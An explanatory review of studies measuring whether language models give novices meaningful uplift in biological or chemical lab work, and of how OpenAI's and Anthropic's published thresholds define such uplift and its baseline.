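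*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. On one task, participants had to choose materials and a method before starting. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with models as having requested the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. These findings cast some doubt on the view, which some people took from the original result, that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that text can't teach.

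The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The 41% may be too high an estimate for everyone else, because people who planned well may also have been better at lab work. Even so, a null result with models from mid-2025 is weak evidence that current models are safe.

In their computer-based study, Zhang and colleagues describe novices as 4.16 times more accurate with models, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no models.

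Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with models scored 25%. A developer who reports only the model's own score can therefore overstate what a novice would achieve with it today. The gap may shrink as people get better at using models.

The advantage disappeared on one task where both groups were given the key research paper (53% with models, 58% without). The researchers suspect this was because participants no longer had to find the right source. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the explanation is uncertain. If it is right, much of the uplift on other tasks came from help with finding information rather than understanding it.

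In their planning trials, Gupta and colleagues divided people with limited technical training into three groups. One planned without a model, one planned with a model, and one planned without a model and then revised the plan with one. Experts scored the plans without knowing how each was produced. The researchers counted uplift as material only if the gain was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new plans and revisions.

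Only the radiological domain met that standard. Yet experts rated between 19% and 69% of the model's assistance as expert-level, depending on the domain. A test based only on the quality of the instructions would have flagged all four domains. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filters, and no result exceeded the thresholds when the test was repeated. The scores are experts' predictions, because nobody carried out the plans.

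In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, nine of the ten people who used Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten who used Kimi K3. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the study can't support that conclusion because nobody worked without a model. The low scores are somewhat reassuring, but with one of the ten Beam users scoring above zero, the true share of novices who would do so with Beam could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence.

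All four trials recruited mostly novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift separately for different groups, since a lone novice, an organized group and a state start with different capabilities. A state program may gain little relative to what it can already do, but a small improvement could matter more there because the program already has the specialists and equipment to use it.

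### How developers define the harm

Developers' published thresholds are mostly definitions of uplift. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a similar threshold for models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

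Neither document gives a number for "meaningful" or "significantly". Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. With the rule Gupta and colleagues used, a tenth of the scale, readers at least know what would count, though another team might choose a different fraction.

The higher thresholds need different tests. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-funded team that could use a model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. A trial with novices doesn't measure this. Anthropic revised the threshold in May 2026, so a claim that a model falls below it should specify which version of the threshold was used. OpenAI's "Critical" level includes a model that completes the whole process with no human involved. Uplift doesn't apply in that case because no person's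 success rate changes, so a tester has to measure what the model can do alone.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of people. If each of five successive models raises novices' success rate by a fifth over the previous model, each increase looks small, but together they raise the rate about 2.5-fold. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline shows this cumulative increase. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline is hard to recreate because participants have since used chatbots and the internet has changed. Comparing a new model with one that people can already use, as the Beam trial did, measures only what the new release adds.

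Developers have sometimes acted before they had proof of uplift. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that it tightened protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" significant help with weapons. OpenAI has since said that it "cannot rule out" critical capabilities in computer security for one of its models. A developer who adopts this standard needs an upper limit on the uplift and a stated threshold to compare it with, not just a trial that failed to find an effect. The laboratory trial's plausible range extended to a factor of 2.62, so it could rule out significant help only if the developer's threshold were at least that high.
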